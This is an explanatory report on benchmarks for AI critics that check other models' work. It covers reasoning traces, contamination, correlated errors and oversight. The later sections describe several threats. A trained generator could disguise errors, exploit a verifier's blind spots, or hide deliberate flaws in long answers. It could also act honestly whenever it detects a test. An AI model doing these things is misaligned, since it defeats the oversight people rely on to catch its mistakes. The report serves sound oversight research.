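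A benchmark of open models' traces can't show how well a critic would read private ones, because a critic that does well on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning may do badly on another model's. A developer that keeps its model's traces private can test critics on them internally, but others would have to trust the result unless an independent evaluator had access to the traces. A benchmark's builders should at least state whether critics read full traces, summaries or only final answers, because a score on one doesn't show how well a critic would do on the others.

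A full trace may also fail to reflect how the model reached its answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) studies artificial school problems for which a program can check every reasoning step. It argues that if correct answers often come with invalid traces, a trace's properties are not straightforward evidence of the model's underlying reasoning. It also points out that developers mostly reward reasoning models for the outcome, not for each step.

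How much this matters depends on what the supervisor wants to know. A valid proof settles whether a theorem is true, however the model found the proof. But a plausible trace may be worthless for learning why a model recommended a drug or deleted a file. A critic can find every false statement in the trace and still not notice that the real reason is missing. No marking rule based on the text alone can fix this, because the experts who label the trace see only the same text.

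Some experimental models do their intermediate reasoning without text. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked such a model's preferred answer across its internal steps. In 32% of cases the model settled on one answer and then switched to another, and it was more accurate in these cases than in the rest. The model evidently revises its work, but it leaves no written trace for a critic to read.

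### Mark the trace or the final solution?

To decide whether to accept a result, it is better to mark the final solution than the chain of thought. The final solution is the model's submitted answer, and other people will rely on it. It normally contains no withdrawn claims, so the ordinary marking rules apply. It is also much shorter. The solutions in Hard2Verify, which were already slow to label, have about 9 steps, compared with about 154 in the traces that Wang and colleagues' panel reviewed.

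But a final solution can leave out the step that went wrong. If our model had written only "Removing the numbers counted twice leaves 31", a critic could mark the answer wrong but would need the trace to find the bad subtraction. Traces can also show that the model identified a difficulty but did not address it, or that it tested a general claim on three cases and then presented it as proved. In the final solution, the same claim may look like a standard result.

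Traces are also more useful for a critic that has to stop a model early, and for training a model to correct itself. Wang and colleagues gave Nemotron 3 Super a second attempt at the problems in its flagged traces. It got 71.2% right when told only which steps the panel had objected to, and 76.2% when also told what was wrong and how serious it was. The panel's objections were therefore of some use, even though no expert had checked them.

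Reading the trace as well as the final solution could make a critic more or less accurate at judging the solution. The trace may reveal a gap in the solution, or its long and confident reasoning may lead the critic to accept one. Researchers could test this by giving the same critics the same solutions with and without the traces, and scoring their judgments against expert labels of the solutions alone.

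For a benchmark that includes reasoning traces, the most useful label is probably the first uncorrected error that affects the answer, with errors the model later corrected recorded separately. Critics could then get credit for finding the uncorrected error without losing marks for mentioning the corrected ones.

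## How do contamination and age affect the scores?

Even with perfect labels, a benchmark can give a misleading score if the critic has seen the material before. Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions, answers or labels in a model's training data. It can help a critic in three ways:

- Leaked answers: the critic has seen the question and its correct answer, so it can reject any solution that ends differently. This inflates scores for verdicts much more than scores for localization or explanations.
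- Leaked labels: the critic has seen the experts' notes on the same solutions. This inflates every score, including explanation match.
- A familiar generator: the critic's training included text by the generator, so it knows that model's habits. This can inflate scores on that generator's answers without making the critic any better on another's.

Leaked answers matter more for critics than for models that answer questions. A model that answers questions gets one mark for each answer it remembers, but a critic can use one remembered answer to reject every wrong answer to the same question. If it remembers that the answer to our question about multiples of 4 and 6 is 33, it can reject both the solution that ends in 37 and the trace that ends in 31. Collecting fresh errors from newer generators doesn't solve this if the questions stay the same.

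Many collections of natural errors reuse public questions. The questions in ProcessBench come from the test sets of four public datasets. Wang and colleagues argue that high scores on it may partly reflect memorized solutions, though they did not measure this.

A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a critic catches a share F of flawed solutions by reading them. It also remembers the answers to a share s of the questions, and a share w of the flawed solutions end in a wrong answer. If it rejects every solution that contradicts a remembered answer, then:

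catch rate = F + s × w × (1 − F)

On ProcessBench's grade-school problems, w is 97%. Two critics that would catch 40% and 90% of flawed solutions without remembering any answers would catch 87% and 98% if each remembered 80% of the answers. The gap between them would shrink from 50 points to 11. On the Omni-MATH problems, where w is only 66%, the weaker critic would catch 72% if it remembered the same share of answers.

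### How much has leaked?

A figure of 80% is realistic for at least one model. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models, which have not yet had the training that turns models into assistants. Each model was given a few solved examples and a test question, and was allowed to keep writing after its answer. The researchers then counted the other test questions that it reproduced word for word with their official answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80.1% of the GSM8K test set and 34.6% of GPQA-Main, the larger set from which GPQA Diamond comes. The other three models reproduced between 0.8% and 5.1% of GSM8K and none of GPQA-Main.

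Such large differences between models can change a ranking. ERNIE had the highest average score of the four over 20 benchmarks, but the lowest once the researchers counted every reproduced question as wrong. That adjustment is harsh, because the model might have solved some of those questions anyway. But the count of reproduced questions is a minimum. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) points out that test questions also reach training data through paraphrases, teaching materials and written solutions, which a search for exact copies would miss.

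A benchmark's difficulty is a poor substitute for checking whether its questions have leaked. ERNIE reproduced a third of GPQA's graduate-level questions but none from MATH-500, a sample of competition problems, or from two much easier tests of common sense. These results don't fit well with the argument in *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) that hard questions are less likely to leak because specialists write them in controlled settings and fewer copies circulate.

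A model can also see a question in training and still get it wrong. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers trained a small model on data that included three copies of six benchmarks. It scored 53.3% on average, compared with 42.5% for the same model trained on a similar amount of clean data. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the scores were 40.0% and 21.7%, so the contaminated model still failed most of the questions it had seen three times.

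### Evidence about critics

Few researchers have directly measured contamination in critic benchmarks. Yeadon and colleagues found that giving critics a reference answer raised their balanced accuracy by about 16 points. This may be the best estimate of how much leaked answers raise scores, since seeing a reference answer has much the same effect as remembering it perfectly. Models recall leaked answers less reliably than that, so the usual effect is probably smaller.

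*HALLMARK* (2026) is one of the few tests of how critics do on material newer than their training data. It asks them to check whether citations are genuine, including citations to papers that appeared after most of the models had finished training. Gemini 2.5 Flash did much worse on recent papers, with a false-alarm rate of 59.5%. More recent training data did not reliably prevent this, because a model may have seen a paper and still be unable to recall it. Citation checking depends unusually heavily on memory, so the effect on critics of mathematical proofs could be much smaller.

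There is less evidence about leaked labels. Before Zheng and colleagues trained their process reward model on PRM800K, a public collection of human-labelled solution steps, they removed every problem that also appears in ProcessBench. Anyone who trains a critic on PRM800K needs to do the same. Hard2Verify's labels have been public since 2025, but with the original prompt, GPT-5.4 scored no higher than GPT-5. This is mildly reassuring, although GPT-5.4's training data may predate the labels.

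The evidence of contamination is clearer for AI agents. Terminal-Bench 4.0 grades agents' work with hidden tests. One task asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale but doesn't give the range of each voice. When Kimi K3.1 Pro was asked to list its instructions, it stated all four ranges that the hidden test checks. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, an automatic judge found signs of such recall as the model worked on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An earlier study found that the model kept following a remembered rule even after researchers changed the task to contradict it. A critic that had memorized labels might similarly report an error that someone had already fixed.

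The effect of a familiar generator is harder to predict. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had three models write answers to 30,000 prompts and trained small "student" models on each set. The three original models then judged which of two students had answered better. The researchers measured by what percentage a judge's win rate for its own student exceeded the average of the two judges' rates for that student. If a judge gave its own student 64% and the other judge gave it 36%, the average would be 50% and the excess 28%.

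The average excess reached 27.9% for GPT-4o paired with Gemini 1.5 Flash, but was close to zero for GPT-4o paired with Llama 3.3 70B. These figures measure preferences between whole answers, so they are weak evidence of how well a model finds errors. Still, a critic with the same bias would accept more flawed answers from a related generator, so familiarity could lower its score as well as raise it.

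### How to test for contamination

A critic that relies on remembered answers should do much better on verdicts than on explanations, but so should a critic that solves the question itself instead of checking the solution. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) reports that reasoning models sometimes do the latter on ProcessBench. To tell these apart, researchers could compare the gap between verdict and explanation scores on old public questions with the gap on new questions of similar difficulty. A wider gap on the old questions suggests memory, because the critic can solve both kinds but can remember only the old ones.

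Flawed solutions that reach the right answer are also useful, because a critic that relies on a remembered answer is likely to accept them. *PRIME* (2026) tests whether critics reject such solutions in mathematics and engineering, and *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) documents them in olympiad mathematics. If a critic catches 90% of flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 30% of those with right ones, it is probably comparing final answers with a correct answer that it either remembered or worked out.

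Neither test would detect leaked labels, because a critic that has memorized the experts' notes can also explain the errors. Researchers could instead correct the recorded error and check whether the critic still reports it. They would need to do the same with unpublished solutions for comparison, because some critics object to both the original and the corrected answer even when neither was in their training data.

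The most direct test for contamination is to compare a critic's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff, but the two groups may differ in other ways. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on Linux kernel crashes, which involves repairing code rather than criticizing it. It reports that on bugs developers had fixed before the cutoff, the model had a 6.85% advantage in resolving the crash and a 22.73% advantage in producing a patch nearly identical to the developers' own. The larger advantage in matching the developers' patches suggests that the model had memorized some of them.

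By contrast, *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) found that GPT-4o correctly judged 80.5% of claims dated after its cutoff and only 72.6% of those dated before it. Contamination can't explain higher accuracy on newer claims, which may have been easier. Some of the newer claims also concerned events from before the cutoff. The cutoff can be uncertain too, since *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that many models have several partial cutoffs from different phases of training.

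Testing two critics with different training cutoffs on the same questions removes much of this problem. Suppose the newer critic leads by 20 points on questions that only it could have seen, and by 8 points on questions that neither could have seen. Greater skill should help it on both groups, so the extra 12 points on the first group may come from memory. Researchers would still need to check that the older critic isn't scoring close to zero or 100% on either group, because that would distort the newer critic's lead.

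The way a critic answers might also show that it is recalling a known answer. In *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), a small study of coding problems, a model gave no reasoning in any of the 15 trials where it recited a known fix, and it took about 6 seconds on average. In the 30 trials where it worked the problem out, it always gave its reasoning and took about 18 seconds. These differences are less useful for testing critics that must always write an explanation. Another report had led to one problem being suspected of contamination, but it showed no sign of recall in this study's trials, so researchers need to test each critic separately.

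### Which defences work?

Recent competition problems protect a benchmark from contamination only for a while. Pandit and colleagues chose problems from 2024 onwards, but a critic trained in 2026 could have official solutions to many of them in its training data.

Open-ended proofs offer more lasting protection against leaked answers, because the critic has no short answer to remember. But the critic may remember the official proof, which would help it notice a missing case. Remembering it could also lead the critic to reject a valid proof that takes a different route.

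Benchmark builders can also change an old question so that the remembered answer is wrong. If our question asked about the numbers up to 200, the answer would be 67, and a critic that still relied on the remembered answer of 33 would reject correct solutions. The generators would have to attempt the new version, and experts would need to label the new solutions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports how changes of this kind affected coding agents on 89 familiar tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, though some of the altered tasks may also have been harder.

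The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists hidden labels and canary strings among the defences against contamination. A canary string is a unique piece of text that benchmark builders put in their files so that developers can find the files and leave them out of training. It works only if developers look for it and their copy of the file still contains it.

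Keeping the whole test set private is safer, but then outsiders can't check the labels, which matters because even expert labels are often wrong. To test a closed critic, researchers also have to send the questions and solutions to its developer's servers, though the labels can stay private. A reasonable compromise is to publish a random sample and let independent experts audit the rest in confidence.

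Researchers can also publish the method and replace the test items. Litvak favors this approach for his planted errors, since anyone can repeat the exercise on ten new papers. Natural errors take much more work to replace, because experts have to find and label new ones.

### Natural errors get old

A critic benchmark can become outdated even if nothing leaks. For example, GPT-4 made all the natural errors in Adversarial MedQA, and newer models may make different mistakes that are harder to find. Newer models may also write longer solutions. Wang and colleagues found that the solutions leading 2025 models wrote for Hard2Verify average about 2,000 tokens, compared with about 760 for those that older open models wrote for ProcessBench's olympiad-level problems. Differences in the problems and instructions probably explain some of this gap.

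An old benchmark can therefore exaggerate progress in oversight. The critic in the earlier example misses 5% of arithmetic slips and 60% of unjustified assumptions. If the benchmark and the generator in use both have equal numbers of each, the critic misses 32.5% of the errors in both places. If a new critic then halves both miss rates, but 90% of a new generator's errors are unjustified assumptions, the overall miss rate falls to about 16% on the old benchmark but only to about 27% in use.

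Low scores probably stay informative for longer than high ones. A critic that misses most of GPT-4's mistakes is unlikely to do well on subtler errors from a 2026 model, but one that catches nearly all of GPT-4's mistakes may still miss the newer ones.

### Keeping scores both comparable and current

With a fixed set, researchers can compare critics over time, but the set gradually leaks and its errors get old. A refreshed set stays relevant, but a lower score could mean worse critics, harder questions, subtler errors or stricter labels. A benchmark can combine the two by crossing old and new questions with old and new generators:

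| | Old questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Old generators | Allows comparison with past scores | Shows the effect of changing the questions |
| New generators | Shows how the errors have changed, but remembered answers can inflate scores | Gives the main score |

Old generators' solutions to old questions already have labels. At Hard2Verify's rate of 2.5 hours per solution, experts could label 200 new solutions in 500 hours, perhaps 120 for the main score and 40 for each of the other two groups. The same experts should relabel a few old solutions, without being told which ones are old, to check whether the marking has become stricter.

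Researchers also need critics that don't change. Litvak notes that some providers update a model without changing its name, and that the two commercial reviewing tools he tested give no version number. An open model with fixed weights avoids this problem, and it can't have learned anything from questions written after its training.

Suppose such a critic catches 60% of the errors in the 2026 set and 50% in the 2027 set, while a new critic catches 65% in the 2027 set. On the same errors, the new critic is 15 points better, but comparing its 65% with the old critic's 60% from 2026 would suggest an improvement of only 5 points. The fixed critic may eventually miss almost every error, so the researchers should add a newer one each year and run both for a while.

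The main set could stay private for a year and then become public, which would let outsiders check the labels. It would also allow another test for contamination, comparing a new critic's lead over the fixed critic on the published set and on the new private set. If the lead is much larger on the published set, leaks are a likely cause, though the new set's errors come from new generators and might suit one critic better than the other.

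Small changes from year to year would still be hard to interpret. For single critics on Hard2Verify's 200 solutions, Wang and colleagues report 95% intervals of about 3 to 7 points either side of the balanced F1. The intervals for groups of 40 solutions would be much wider, so these groups could reveal a large shift in difficulty but not a gradual one.

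## Which errors do these benchmarks leave out?

A benchmark can include a natural error only if a person, a test or an answer key detected it, so its natural errors are not a random sample of the generator's mistakes. The natural bugs in OpenAI's study of CriticGPT, for example, were ones that people had already caught. Benchmarks leave out the errors that every checker missed, which are the ones a supervisor most needs help with.

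Suppose a generator writes 1,000 answers, of which 200 are flawed, and experts notice the flaw in 120 of them. A critic then reads all 1,000:

| | Flawed answers | Caught by the critic | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts noticed the flaw | 120 | 108 | 90% |
| Experts missed the flaw | 80 | 20 | 25% |
| All | 200 | 128 | 64% |

The critic catches 90% of the flawed answers that the benchmark lists, but it misses 36% of all the flawed answers. The benchmark also counts 20 of the critic's correct catches as false alarms, because it lists the 80 answers with unnoticed flaws as correct. If the critic also wrongly flags 20 of the 800 answers that really are correct, its recorded false-alarm rate is 40 in 880 (4.5%), even though half of those alarms are justified.

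The 25% is invented, and nobody can measure the real figure from the benchmark, because it has no record of the errors that experts missed. Those errors are probably harder for critics to find too. But a critic may notice things that a tired reader skips, such as a changed sign deep in a long calculation.

Researchers can estimate how many errors the experts missed the way ecologists estimate animal populations. Suppose one expert finds 90 errors, another finds 80, and 60 are on both lists. The first expert found 60 of the second's 80, or 75%. If they worked independently, the first expert's 90 errors are about 75% of the total, so the total is about 120. Together the experts found 110, so they missed about 10. However, the lists would be the same if the answers also contained 50 errors that neither expert could recognize, so the estimate leaves such errors out.

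### Selecting errors by disagreement

If two models give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, and you can tell this without reading their reasoning. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used this to collect hard cases with little effort. The aim was to learn whether a weak judge does better when two stronger models debate, each defending a fixed answer, or when they try to resolve their disagreement together.

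The researchers paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and the open models GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. Each pair answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and SuperGPQA, a broader graduate-level set. The researchers kept the 620 cases in which exactly one of the two models chose the official answer. Judges were right in 62.1% of these cases after a collaborative discussion and 49.2% after a debate.

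The same filter would suit a critic benchmark in some ways. Each flawed answer comes with another model's answer to the same question that matches the answer key, so a critic couldn't do well just by recognizing hard questions. The filter also removes many questions with wrong keys, because two models that both answer such a question correctly will agree. But it drops every question that both models got wrong, including those where they made the same mistake.

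Other results from the experiment suggest how much those questions matter. When GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 worked together, they ended in agreement in 365 of 367 cases, and the judge, GPT-4o mini, accepted the agreed answer in 363 of them. The judge's published accuracy implies that it was wrong in about 149 cases (41%). Nearly all of these must be what Jiang and colleagues call "agreement traps", where the models settle on a wrong answer even though one of them started with the right one. The judge rejected only two agreed answers, so it caught almost none of the models' shared mistakes.

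### How often do models make the same mistake?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used published answers from two leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a question wrongly. Among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

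Models should share wrong answers more often than random picking would predict, because question writers make some wrong options more tempting than others. It is more worrying that accurate models agreed on their errors more than weak ones did, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared developers and, where they had the data, shared architectures. They also used some models to mark the others' answers. The markers scored weaker models too highly, because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given.

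Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA, which corrects for the fact that two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models pick the same option, given the probabilities they assign to each option. Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree if they spread their wrong choices evenly. For example, two independent models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² / 3 = 65.3% of them. If the two models being compared have that accuracy and agree on 85%, CAPA is (0.85 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.57. Independent models score 0 and identical ones can score up to 1.

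The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in its group. CAPA rose with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain much of the trend.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without a reference answer. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher scores are deserved, since models similar to a good judge tend to be good. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was 10 percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions.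 The researchers caution that they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions and didn't show that it causes the bias.

#### Newer models

The pattern appears in recent models too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had models choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. On 400 pairs from RewardBench, a public test set, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

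If two models each have an error rate p and their errors have a correlation ρ, then:

share of one model's errors that the other also gets wrong = p + ρ × (1 − p)

With p = 8% and ρ = 0.56, selection by disagreement would discard about 60% of each model's errors. If the errors were independent, it would discard only 8%.

Pairing a strong model with a weak one would reduce shared errors only slightly. Their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 in this study, but the weak models were wrong about a third of the time. A weak model would therefore still share roughly 43% of a strong model's errors, compared with 48% for a typical pair of strong models from different developers. It would also disagree with the strong model very often just because it was wrong itself.

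Using many models helps more, though less than their number suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences. They had to decide whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The reference was the most common answer among 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

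effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. The models were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of those, so in 29 cases all nine gave the same wrong answer. Selecting only items on which the models disagreed would miss just those 29 cases, but someone would have to sort through all 681 of the selected items. The sentences were also often ambiguous, so some of the 29 "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose.

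#### Shared mistakes or wrong labels?

Wrong labels could explain some of the apparent similarity. Suppose 4% of the labels in a set of two-way choices are wrong, and two judges each choose the right answer 96% of the time, with independent mistakes. Each judge's recorded accuracy is about 92%. Both judges are usually right on the mislabelled pairs, so both are usually marked wrong there. The correlation between their recorded errors is then about 0.46, not far below the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured.

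They tested the effect of wrong labels on ten judges made from older open models, and reversing up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation. Those judges were right only 63% of the time, so wrong labels accounted for a small part of their recorded errors. Wrong labels could matter much more for judges that are right 92% of the time. Experts would have to recheck the pairs where all the strong judges disagreed with the label to settle this.

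Selecting only questions on which the models disagree leaves out those where they all give the same answer and it differs from the answer key. These questions would be valuable to a critic benchmark, because each is either mislabelled or shows a mistake that several of the best models share. It would be better to also send experts a sample of the questions on which all the models agree, including some where their answer matches the key and some where it doesn't.

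Choosing the same wrong option is also different from overlooking a flaw in a written argument. Two models can reach the same wrong answer through different reasoning, and each might detect the mistake in the other's reasoning. Hard2Verify gave no clear evidence that a model cannot detect its own mistakes, but its labels cover only the mistakes that mathematicians noticed.

### Subjects where errors are hard to establish

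Most critic benchmarks concentrate on mathematics and code. Even DeltaBench, which also covers science and general reasoning, takes 76% of its reasoning traces from those two subjects. Researchers can find errors in these subjects and defend their labels because a wrong proof has a step that doesn't follow and a wrong program fails a test.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) distinguish between "crisp" and "fuzzy" tasks. Crisp tasks have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a bus. The difficult ones are those that people systematically misjudge. The researchers think that research on making AI safe contains many of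 these difficult tasks.

One example is judging what a group of studies shows together. Suppose ten papers each find no sign that a new model is dangerous. Each paper would always get this result if the model were safe, and half the time if it were dangerous. If a reader starts with a 50% probability that the model is dangerous and treats the papers as independent, that probability falls to 0.1%. But if all ten papers rest on one assumption, so that they are right or wrong together, they count as a single paper and the probability falls only to 33%.

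Every sentence in those ten papers could be true, because the mistake is in how the reader combines the papers. A critic that checked each paper for a faulty step would find nothing. Most benchmarks give a critic one answer at a time, so they can't contain errors of this kind.

Omissions are hard to include for a similar reason. When a report leaves out a failed experiment or an obvious alternative explanation, an annotator has no sentence to mark. In Litvak's study, all seven planted errors that no AI reviewer found were omissions.

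Experts may notice the same weak evidence or poor judgement but disagree about whether it's an error. One might reject a recommendation based on a single small trial, while another might accept it because no better evidence exists. A benchmark that drops disputed items will drop most of these cases, even though such judgements make up much of the work a supervisor has to check. Its builders could instead record the share of experts who objected and compare it with the critic's confidence.

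Bowkis and colleagues suggest using completed research projects whose results came out after a model's training data ends. Researchers could give the generator the evidence available at the time, ask it for a conclusion, and compare that with what people later found. This would identify some wrong conclusions without relying on anyone's opinion of the reasoning. Experts would still have to decide whether the reasoning was at fault, because a sensible conclusion can turn out wrong and a careless one right.

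Forecasting has a similar advantage, since events eventually show which predictions were wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the predictions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against the 0.1–0.3 it gives as typical for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes everyone's forecast wrong in the same direction. But the gap between models and people suggests that shared mistakes are also common in tasks that require judgement.

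### Errors that survive training

A benchmark's errors come from a particular generator at a particular time, and developers may later train that generator to satisfy a critic. Bowkis and colleagues argue, without having measured the effect, that this kind of optimization concentrates mistakes where reviewers are least likely to catch them. If people reward work that looks right to them, the model learns to avoid the mistakes they notice, so most of the remaining mistakes are ones they miss.

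A simple calculation shows how it could work. Suppose a generator makes 80 errors that are easy to spot and 20 that are hard to spot, and a critic catches 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. Training then removes every error that the critic caught:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to spot | 80 | 8 |
| Hard to spot | 20 | 16 |
| Total errors | 100 | 24 |
| Critic's catch rate | 76% | 43% |

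Training makes the generator much better, and the number of errors the critic misses falls from 24 to about 14. But on a benchmark built from the old errors, the critic would still catch 76%. If the generator learns to disguise half of the caught errors instead of correcting them, the number the critic misses after training rises to 44.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, and then judge one another's solutions without seeing the official answers. The judges rejected a smaller share of the wrong solutions when a stronger model had written them. Question difficulty had no consistent effect on this share, although judges accepted more of the correct solutions to easier questions. Harder questions may therefore not make up for using a weak model to generate the errors, at least when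 researchers mark solutions only by their final answers.

In this study, one judge's catch rate fell from 68% to 17% as the generators got stronger, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026). That paper brings together 58 studies of errors by verifiers, the programs or models that decide which answers a model in training gets rewarded for. It concludes that a verifier's accuracy before training is a poor predictor of how reliable it remains during training.

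A model in training can learn to exploit a verifier's weaknesses. Occasional random errors by the verifier mostly slow learning. But if the verifier wrongly accepts any answer that begins with a certain phrase, and the model happens to produce that phrase, training will reward it and the model will use it more often. A weakness that affected very few answers in the original test can end up affecting nearly all of the model's answers.

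Most of the studies used mathematical tasks, and many of the verifiers only compared final answers, so the results may not fully apply to critics that explain their objections. Gupta and Joshi also describe it as a hypothesis that verifiers get less accurate as training proceeds when a reference answer is available. Still, anyone who plans to train a generator against a critic should test the critic again afterwards. They could collect the generator's errors on the same questions before and after training, and have experts label both sets without knowing which is which. Questions with checkable answers are safest, because training may also have made the errors harder for the experts to see.

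### Errors meant to deceive

An honest generator makes mistakes by accident, so it has no incentive to hide them. In the example about multiples of 4 and 6, it states its false claim openly. A deceptive generator could leave out that claim to get a supervisor to accept 37. It could also put the flaw in a part of a long answer that critics tend to check badly, and surround it with detailed, correct work.

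A critic's miss rate on honest mistakes doesn't show how often it would miss deliberate ones. The difference could be large, because a deceptive generator can try several versions of an error and submit the one most likely to pass. It might also behave honestly whenever it detects signs of a test, in which case a collection of its natural errors would contain no deliberate ones.

Research on oversight often sets this problem aside. Jiang and colleagues assume that their models generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and say that a fundamentally dishonest model would be a problem for both their methods. Bowkis and colleagues leave out deliberate sabotage because they want to show that automated research could mislead people even without it.

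Planted and semi-natural errors can cover some of what these benchmarks leave out. In an early example, Saunders and colleagues used misleading summaries that people had written to contain a hard-to-detect flaw. Bowkis and colleagues propose a larger exercise in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. The first team would have a record of the errors, so the test could include ones that every checker misses, as well as omissions and conclusions that rest on weak evidence.

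A test of this kind is more informative when the critic fails. If a critic misses errors that a current model hid on request, it would probably miss similar ones from a model with its own reasons to hide them. A critic that catches them all may only have faced a model that was not good enough at hiding errors or did not know the critic's weaknesses. The team hiding the errors should therefore be allowed to test its attempts against the critic and keep the ones it misses, as OpenAI's contractors did when they planted bugs. The resulting miss rate would apply to errors selected in this way and would not estimate how often a deceptive model would succeed in ordinary use.
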